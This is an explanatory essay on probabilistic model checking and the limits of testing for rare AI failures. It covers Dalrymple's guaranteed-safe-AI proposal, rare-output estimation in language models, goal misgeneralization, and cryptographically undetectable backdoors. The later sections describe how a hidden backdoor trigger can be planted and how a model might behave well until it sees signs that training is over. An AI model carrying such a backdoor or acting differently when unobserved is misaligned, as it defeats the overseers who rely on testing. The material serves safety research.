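# Guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophic failure: probabilistic model checking and the limits of proof outside tested conditions

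## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to fail. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, including chance events, and a program calculates the probability of a specified failure in that model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to show that randomised algorithms were correct, and describes later uses on airbags, pacemakers and spacecraft. For safety, the most useful result is an upper bound, a number that the probability of failure in the model provably does not exceed.

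In August 2023 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as "davidad", proposed obtaining such bounds for very powerful AI systems. The proposal takes up a few lines of the post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

### Dalrymple's argument

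The argument appears under item 4 of Dalrymple's list of 13 problems, "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution". An AI system can learn a goal that fits its designers' intentions during training but departs from them in new situations. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which sorts research agendas by Dalrymple's list, has 29 agendas under item 4, more than under any other item.

Dalrymple starts from the state space, the collection of all situations a system could be in. A property tested on only part of that space may fail on the rest. This premise holds even for a system that passed every test, but it doesn't specify how likely such a failure is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI evaluated it in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

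More testing covers more of the space of possible conditions but usually leaves most of it untested. According to Dalrymple, failures in the untested remainder can be ruled out only by an argument for a universally quantified statement, which is a claim about every member of a stated set. His claim that nothing else can rule them out is contestable. As evidence that such arguments exist, he cites VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that prove statements about neural networks. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that an AI system that has to supply a machine-checked proof with its code must get every case right, whereas ordinary tests check only the cases somebody thought of.

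Proving that no catastrophe will ever happen would require knowing enough about the world to rule out every unlucky coincidence, and nobody will know that much. Dalrymple therefore aims for a weaker claim, that the probability of a catastrophe is at most p, and proposes using stochastic model checking (another name for probabilistic model checking) to find p. The bound must still cover every case the model allows, including those nobody has tried.

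### The terms, on an infusion pump

A hospital infusion pump is simple enough to illustrate these terms. Manufacturers recalled infusion pumps 87 times from 2005 through 2009, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, and the agency concluded that many of the problems appeared to come from deficient design and engineering. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) studies the published requirements for one pump that gives patients pain relief. The pump delivers a slow baseline flow, an extra dose when the patient presses a button, and an extra dose spread over many minutes when a clinician requests one. After certain alarms, it slows to a trickle that keeps the needle from clotting.

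A *state* of this pump is everything about it that affects what happens next: the delivery mode, the amount of drug given in the last hour, the time since the last extra dose, and whether the sensors work. A *run* is a sequence of states that the pump can pass through, starting when someone switches it on. Even small systems have many states. Merz's *An introduction to model checking* uses a deliberately crude model of a lift as a teaching example, which has 6,151 states with four floors and 194,556 with six.

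*Failure states* are the states to avoid, here those in which the patient has received more than the safe amount. A *property* is a statement that is true or false of a run, such as "the pump never enters a failure state". A *specification* turns the property into a requirement with a tolerance, such as "over three days of treatment, the probability of entering a failure state is at most one in a million". A manufacturer's list of requirements is not a specification in this sense, and can conflict with one. Vašíček and colleagues translated the pump's written requirements into logic and used automated reasoning to find a violation of a safety property that could lead to an overdose. The people who wrote the requirements confirmed the problem.

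Whether the pump overdoses anyone also depends on things outside it: how often the patient presses the button, how sensors wear out, what a tired nurse types in. A *world model* describes these surroundings and how they respond to the system's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues write it as a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

which takes a state from the set S and an action from the set A, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation (from O) and the next state. If the modeller knows the probabilities, the set has one member. If the modeller knows only that the patient may or may not press the button, the set holds a distribution for each possibility, and the bound has to hold whichever of them comes about. Computer scientists call a choice without a probability *nondeterminism*. The standard questions for a model checker, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in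 *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain, concern either every way of settling such choices or some way of settling them. A safety bound needs "every", so the checker looks for the largest probability of failure that any pattern of choices can produce.

The *verifier* is the algorithm that takes the world model and the system's policy (the rule the system uses to choose actions) and assesses how likely the system is to violate the specification. Its answer may be a *bound*, which the true probability provably does not exceed, or an *estimate*, which may be too low.

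The difference can be large. Suppose the pump has two safeguards against overdose, a dose limit in its software and a sensor that measures the flow, and each misses a dangerous dose with probability at most 1/1,000. If they miss independently, both miss with probability at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues do the same calculation for redundant sensors in a driverless car. But a nurse who enters the wrong drug concentration can defeat both safeguards, because the software then computes the wrong dose and the sensor measures only volume. If we don't know how the two failures are related, the lowest bound we can prove is 1/1,000, the value when both safeguards always miss together. One in a million is only an estimate until somebody shows that the failures are independent.

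*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in software that enforces security rules on AI agents. Some checks in these rules can err. For example, a detector of personal information may miss a fraction of cases. The paper's method computes an upper bound on the probability that the agent breaks a rule, and the bound holds whatever the correlations between the checks.

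A method is *sound* if the upper bound it reports is never below the true probability in the model. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "at most 1" would be sound. Producing a bound low enough to act on is harder.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and place sound bounds at level 9. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than the 2023 argument because it also allows estimates that approach the right value as computing time grows. Such an estimate can still be too low when the computation stops. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe another approximate method, statistical model checking, which simulates many runs of a model and gives a statistical guarantee of the answer's accuracy.

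### Three statements about failure

With these terms it is possible to pull apart three statements that people often treat as one:

- No overdose occurred in n trials.
- In this model, the probability of an overdose is at most p.
- In the world, the probability of an overdose is at most p.

Estimating the probability of future failure from a trial record requires assuming that future use will resemble the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, provided the car keeps operating in the same conditions. They add that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, in which case the inference can fail even though the record is accurate.

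A bound proved in a model is a theorem about a mathematical object, so it covers runs that nobody has tried, and no hospital data could refute it. For the same reason, it does not by itself guarantee anything about the real system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Merz notes that in ordinary software, limits on time and memory often force engineers to check an approximate model, and a pass on that model no longer guarantees that the system itself is correct.

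Patients and regulators care about the probability of failure in the real world, while the proof bounds that probability in a model. Applying the bound to the real world requires assuming that the model is accurate, or that it errs on the safe side by allowing everything the world can do and perhaps more. The proof doesn't support this assumption, so it needs separate evidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation that shows how errors in the model can weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the pump's model takes one step a minute for three days, n is 4,320. If ε is one in a million, the chance that the model goes wrong at some step is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about 0.43%. If the bound on failure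 in the model is also one in a million, the strongest bound we can claim for the world is the sum of the two figures, still about 0.43%. This is more than 4,000 times weaker than the bound in the model, and nearly all of it comes from ε, which is assumed rather than proved.

Strictly read, Dalrymple's argument guarantees the bound only in the model, although the catastrophe he wants to prevent would happen in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to assumptions left implicit in a test procedure, but it does not reduce ε. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 plan for the ARIA programme, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions as machines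 take over the search for proofs, and she wants people to audit these with particular care.

### Two senses of "out of distribution"

The phrase in the title of item 4 is similarly ambiguous. Machine learning researchers call a situation out of distribution when the training or test data did not cover it, or covered it with a very different frequency. But a proof applies to a set that somebody has written down, and that set need not match the data.

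Suppose a neural network sets the pump's flow rate, and its developers trained and tested it on patients weighing 50 to 100 kg. They then prove that the network keeps the flow within a safe limit for every weight from 30 to 150 kg. A 130 kg patient is out of distribution, because the training and test data included no one that heavy. But the proof covers that weight, so the flow stays within the limit however unusual the patient is. A 12 kg child is also out of distribution and is outside the range the proof covers, so the proof gives no reason to expect the network to do either well or badly.

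Dalrymple claims that an argument about all cases can rule out failures out of distribution. This is therefore true only for cases in the set the proof covers, which includes the 130 kg patient but not the child. A proof replaces the boundary of the data, which is often vague and which nobody chose, with a boundary that somebody chose and wrote down.

When the claim concerns a probability, a situation can also fall outside the set in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the model assumes that a patient presses the button with probability 1/20 in any minute, because patients did so in a trial, and that patients on another ward press twice as often. The model still includes every state the pump enters on that ward, but the bound no longer applies because it relied on the 1/20 probability. If the modeller had left the button presses nondeterministic instead, the bound would hold for every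 pattern of pressing, but it would probably be higher.

No dosing rule can make the pump safe in every possible world, because in some of them the vial contains a different drug from the one on the label. This rules out the top option in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of world models, which is to have no world model and require the specification to hold in every possible world. When a guarantee has to leave out some cases, the system needs a way to detect them. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during the journey whether the assumptions about the operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is meant to drive) still hold, and that bring in a backup if they do not. The pump could do something similar for the child by refusing to start at any weight below 30 kg, but it could detect the mislabelled vial only if it had a sensor that could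 tell one drug from another.

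## What testing and simulation can show about rare failures

If a hospital's pumps have delivered thousands of treatments without an overdose, the hospital has some evidence that the pumps are safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how many treatments there were and on whether future treatments will be like them.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each treatment ends in an overdose with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n treatments in a row go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean record very unlikely, so statisticians discard every value of p that would give such a record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left satisfies

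(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

The pump's specification allowed an overdose in at most one in a million three-day treatments. To support that by testing, a manufacturer would have to run three million treatments without an overdose, which would take 1,000 pumps running continuously about 25 years. Supporting a limit of one in a billion would take three billion treatments without an overdose. These figures are minimums, because a single overdose in n treatments raises the upper limit on the probability of an overdose from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

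Such a limit is weaker than a guaranteed bound, because a pump whose true probability of overdose is above 3/n can still have up to a 5% chance of completing n treatments without one. The limit applies to future treatments only if their patients, nurses and wards come from the same distribution as those in the trial.

### Software that must almost never fail

Requirements for life-critical computer systems have often set the probability of failure at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing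 10,000 copies at once. A good estimate of the failure rate would take even longer, because it requires more than one failure.

Testing is difficult mostly because of the number of inputs. A flight-control program handles ten or more a second and could fail on any of them. If a program receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli note that systems this slow are usually not real-time systems.

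Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement that engineers see as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

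Another proposal was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. The very low failure probability then depends on the versions failing independently, like the pump's two safeguards. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, also concluded in 1993 that testing could not confirm ultra-high dependability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

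Engineers usually have more than the test record to go on, such as how the developers worked, what reviewers found and perhaps which parts have been proved correct. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. The engineer states only the prior belief that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything left unstated.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure, before testing, that the software has no fault that can cause a failure. If it does have one, they claim to know nothing about how often it causes failures. After n clean trials, the probability that the next trial fails is

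0.1 × p(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

where p is the failure probability of the faulty version. The worst case is a p of about 1/n, since a much larger p would probably have shown up in the tests and a much smaller one would do little harm. In that case the formula gives about 0.04/n. About 40 million clean trials therefore bring the probability of failure on the next trial down to one in a billion. An engineer who started out thinking every value of p equally likely would need about a billion.

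Prior evidence can thus save a great deal of testing, but the saving depends on the 90% confidence, which the tests can hardly check. Software that fails on average once in 100 million trials has a two-in-three chance of passing 40 million trials without failing. The confidence has to come from elsewhere, possibly from a proof that the software meets its specification.

### What the miles of driverless cars can settle

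Road traffic provides the largest public test record of an AI system in a dangerous setting. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States, 1.09 people died in crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

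Google's project later became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
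| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Death alone | not reported separately | not reported separately | too few miles |

For the first three outcomes, the mileage is more than enough to show a difference from human drivers. The figures for serious injury or death correspond to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

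Waymo states that it has driven too few miles for a significant result on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths at all, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to claim that Waymo does no worse than average. A reasonably precise estimate of its death rate would require 8.8 billion miles, about 32 times its total.

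The record also covers only some driving conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively little, and its cities get hardly any snow. The figures pool many software releases, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. They therefore apply to the current release only if it is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the main result. It covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind a driver would normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with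 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low-speed crashes tend to be milder. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo uses simulation to study fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but a collection of human crashes doesn't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

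### Simulating a model

A computer can simulate a pump or a car far faster than the real one runs. Statistical model checking uses this speed to run many independent simulations, and estimates the failure probability as the fraction of runs that violate the specification. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the answer involves two probabilities: the probability that the system meets its specification, and the confidence that the sampled runs were not misleading.

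A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs. If p is the true probability in the model and p̂ the observed fraction of failures in n runs, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To get an error of at most 0.0001 with 95% confidence, we set ε to 0.0001 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.0001²), or about 184 million runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many states the model has, which is a major advantage of this method. If the pump's model takes one step a minute for three days, 184 million runs take about 800 billion steps. A computer that simulates ten million steps a second finishes them in under a day.

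Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare because it holds for every failure probability p, including values near one half, where the observed fraction of failures varies most. By the rule of three, 30,000 runs without a failure put p below 0.0001 with 95% confidence. Showing that p is below one in a billion by the same rule takes three billion runs without a failure, and getting the error that small with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 10¹⁸ runs.

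Simulation also has trouble with nondeterminism. Whoever builds the simulation must decide when the patient presses the button, or give each moment a probability. The result applies only to that pattern of pressing, and random runs will usually miss the worst pattern.

Simulated runs also come from a model of the system rather than the system itself. Cleaveland and colleagues note that neural network controllers verified as safe in simulation have performed poorly in the real world. Their method estimates the risk in simulation, then adds an allowance for the difference between the simulated and real systems' behaviour.

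### Making rare failures common

Two techniques reduce the number of runs by steering the simulation towards failure and then correcting for the steering.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more likely in the simulation, then weights each one to correct for the change. If the pump's two safeguards fail independently, each missing a dangerous dose in one treatment in 1,000, the true probability of an overdose is one in a million, and 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly show none. An engineer can instead simulate a pump whose safeguards each miss half the time, so that about a quarter of the runs end in an overdose. Because each safeguard misses 500 times more often than in the real pump, each simulated overdose gets a weight of 1/500 × 1/500, or four in a million. Multiplying that weight by the fraction of runs that end in an overdose gives about one in a million, which matches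 the true probability.

The method can also give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose that in one treatment in 100,000 a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration, and that this alone causes an overdose. The true probability of an overdose is then about 11 in a million. If the engineer did not make this mistake more common in the simulation, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 10,000 runs will contain it. If none does, the program reports one in a million, with an apparent error of about 3%. The estimate is still statistically unbiased, because the occasional set of 10,000 runs that contains the mistake gives a figure high enough to correct the average, but a single set will usually give the low figure.

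*Importance splitting*, or multilevel splitting, leaves the probabilities alone and copies promising runs:

1. The engineer chooses a score that rises as a run approaches failure, and a series of thresholds. For the pump, the score could be the amount of drug its software has recorded in the last hour.
2. The program starts 10,000 runs and notes the fraction that reach the first threshold.
3. It discards the rest, copies the successful runs until there are 10,000 again, and lets each copy continue with its own random events.
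4. It repeats this at every threshold, the last of which is the failure itself, and multiplies the fractions together.

If there are three thresholds and one run in 100 passes each one, the estimated probability is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, and the estimate takes only 30,000 runs.

The weak point here is the score, which can miss dangerous runs. If a nurse enters the wrong concentration, the software records a modest dose while the patient receives a dangerous one. The recorded dose is too low to pass the first threshold, so the program discards the run and the final figure leaves out this kind of overdose. Copying can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If only three runs pass a threshold, the next 10,000 all descend from those three and may share whatever was unusual about them.

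### Rare outputs of language models

The same calculation applies to language models on a larger scale, because users send the most popular models billions of requests a day. If each request had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a service that answers a million requests a day would give about one harmful answer a day.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such probabilities can be estimated. They used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random text from eight simple distributions. They counted it as a "failure" when the model ranked one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, and picked tokens with probabilities between one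 in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each estimation method could recover these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two versions of importance sampling did best. They used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to search for text that produced the target token. A third method split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It did better than ordinary sampling.

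Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods of the third kind because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They were partly motivated by the possibility that a model behaves well until it sees signs that its training is over, since a search might never find those signs.

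The search often failed even in Wu and Hilton's small models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same models and distributions and found that importance sampling frequently gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their methods' outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

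Parulekar and Liu's alternative is a form of importance splitting that works on the model's activations, which, unlike text, can be changed by small amounts. The score is the margin between the target token and its closest competitor. The estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, which didn't match the real one at the extremes. Which method did better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. With a heavy penalty, the method that overestimated often did better. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release would probably want a heavy penalty, but a method's tendency to overestimate doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is high enough.

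*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses small tests of full-size models to forecast risks in large deployments. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so each request has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if none appeared in the test. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test set and convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the logarithm of the fraction of requests scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line as ψ increases. They extend this line to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among many more requests than the test contained.

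The experiments tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a chosen sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than the probability of a useful answer. Like the rule of three, the forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution.

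In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful answers appear when somebody keeps asking. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, without trying to get round the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

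To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, the researchers applied importance sampling to the answers. They shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, sampled from this less safe version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This calculation is valid only if the altered model can produce everything the original can, so they mixed some of the original's probabilities back in. The estimates matched those from directly sampling the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison can check the estimates only down to probabilities of around one in 10,000, because 10,000 samples are too few to estimate rarer events reliably.

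*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than an altered one. It regularly shifts sampling towards partial answers that look likely to end badly, based on the model's internal activations. The method resembles importance splitting and needed fewer samples than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

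All these estimates depend on the requests used to produce them. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate that is accurate for one wording can therefore be far too low for another with the same meaning.

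## Why ruling out untested failures takes a statement about every case

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as its input and works correctly for every input except one. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. A billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of including the bad one, and testing every input at a billion a second would take 585 years. But someone who reads the code may quickly spot a line that compares the input with one particular number. Anyone who knows that number can make the program fail every time.

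The fault hardly matters if the inputs are random, because the program then fails about once in 18 billion billion uses, but it does matter when something other than chance picks the inputs.

### The steps of the argument

Dalrymple claims that only an argument about every case can rule out untested failures, because each test result is a fact about one input. Even a billion results cover only the inputs that were tested.

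If a list of tests leaves out at least one input, a flawless program and a program that fails only on an omitted input give the same results on the whole list, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. Ruling out the failure requires something besides the test results, such as the code or an assumption that connects untested inputs with tested ones.

Ruling out failures among the untested inputs means establishing that none of them fails, which is a statement about all of them. Brute force is enough when the inputs are few. For example, a program with a 16-bit input has only 65,536 cases. When there are too many inputs to check one by one, it takes an argument. Dalrymple's "only" is therefore true almost by definition. People disagree about what kind of argument is sufficient, and whether anyone needs to rule failures out this strictly.

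*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a failure that random tests rarely reach can happen every time once a planner chooses the actions. In its experiment, a planner controlled a cart on a track by simulating possible actions in a model of the track. The track had a small reward on the left, a large one on the right, and a wall in front of the large one. At the wall's farthest position, only 0.24% of random runs touched it, so 100 random runs would have a 79% chance of missing it entirely. A model without the wall passes every test in which the cart never touches it. But a planner using that model heads for the large reward, and in the experiment it got stuck against the wall in every episode. This happened without an attacker, because the model's error made the blocked route look best to a planner seeking the highest reward.

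### Goals that fit every training level

*Goal misgeneralization*, the problem in item 4 of Dalrymple's list, is a similar failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a neural network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The network still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

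On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn exactly the same reward, so no number of further levels of that kind could have shown which of the two the network had learned. "Go to the end wall" also fitted the training levels. To test it, the researchers built levels where the player could pass through the end wall. The network went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "go right" over "go to the end wall".

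A success rate can also hide the problem by looking like partial success. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their network got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions, but a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But the experimenters knew which feature to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually chose the gem. A designer who had thought only about the line's position would not have tested for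 that.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A tester who thought of moving the coin would have found the fault in CoinRun at once. A *backdoor* is a fault that someone plants and hides from testers by making the model behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be impossible to find with any feasible amount of testing.

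Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and to sell this as a service. It can do so with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for producing signatures and a public key for checking them:

1. The company adds a component to the classifier that reads some of the application's least significant digits as a signature on the rest, and checks it with the public key.
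2. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its usual answer.
3. If the signature is valid, the added component overrides the answer.
4. To get an application approved, the company signs it with the secret key and writes the signature into those digits.

An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one. The bank therefore cannot find even one application that the altered classifier treats differently from the original. Any classifier can be altered this way if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

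The result applies to people who can only run the classifier. Someone who reads its code may notice the signature check, like the odd comparison in the 64-bit program, but still could not produce an input that sets it off. For two narrower kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell a tampered network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. These networks have one hidden layer with random weights, and the company tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that finding a faint pattern hidden in noise is hard.

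This is a problem for proofs as well as tests. Suppose a program examined a network's weights and certified that small changes to an input never change the answer. If it often certified clean networks and never certified tampered ones, it could tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out for any efficient program. The bank would have to check the training instead. It could supply the random numbers and require the company to prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take the company far more computation than the training alone, and that the approach suits a bank buying computing power better than one buying expertise.

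The difficulty arises only if the clean networks are robust. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can fool the 2022 paper's lattice-based network better than the key's owner can. The 2026 paper's own backdoor works in deep networks with a fixed random first layer and smooth later layers. It lets its owner change an input substantially while barely changing the output. Tampered and clean networks differ mainly in what the trainer knows, and they are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish them. The clean networks also have pairs of very different inputs that give nearly the same output, but finding them without the key would require solving hard lattice problems.

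Not every backdoor can be hidden this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model can learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training procedure. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and ordinary testing may never find any.

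Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and errs on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely for any x and y. Testing can show that the program is right on most inputs, but a guarantee for each input also requires the identity (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y, which holds for all numbers. The paper extends the method to other models, including those whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function.

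### Smoothness

Nobody needs a proof about the whole system, one might object, if similar inputs always give similar outputs. Engineers express this with a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y| for all inputs x and y

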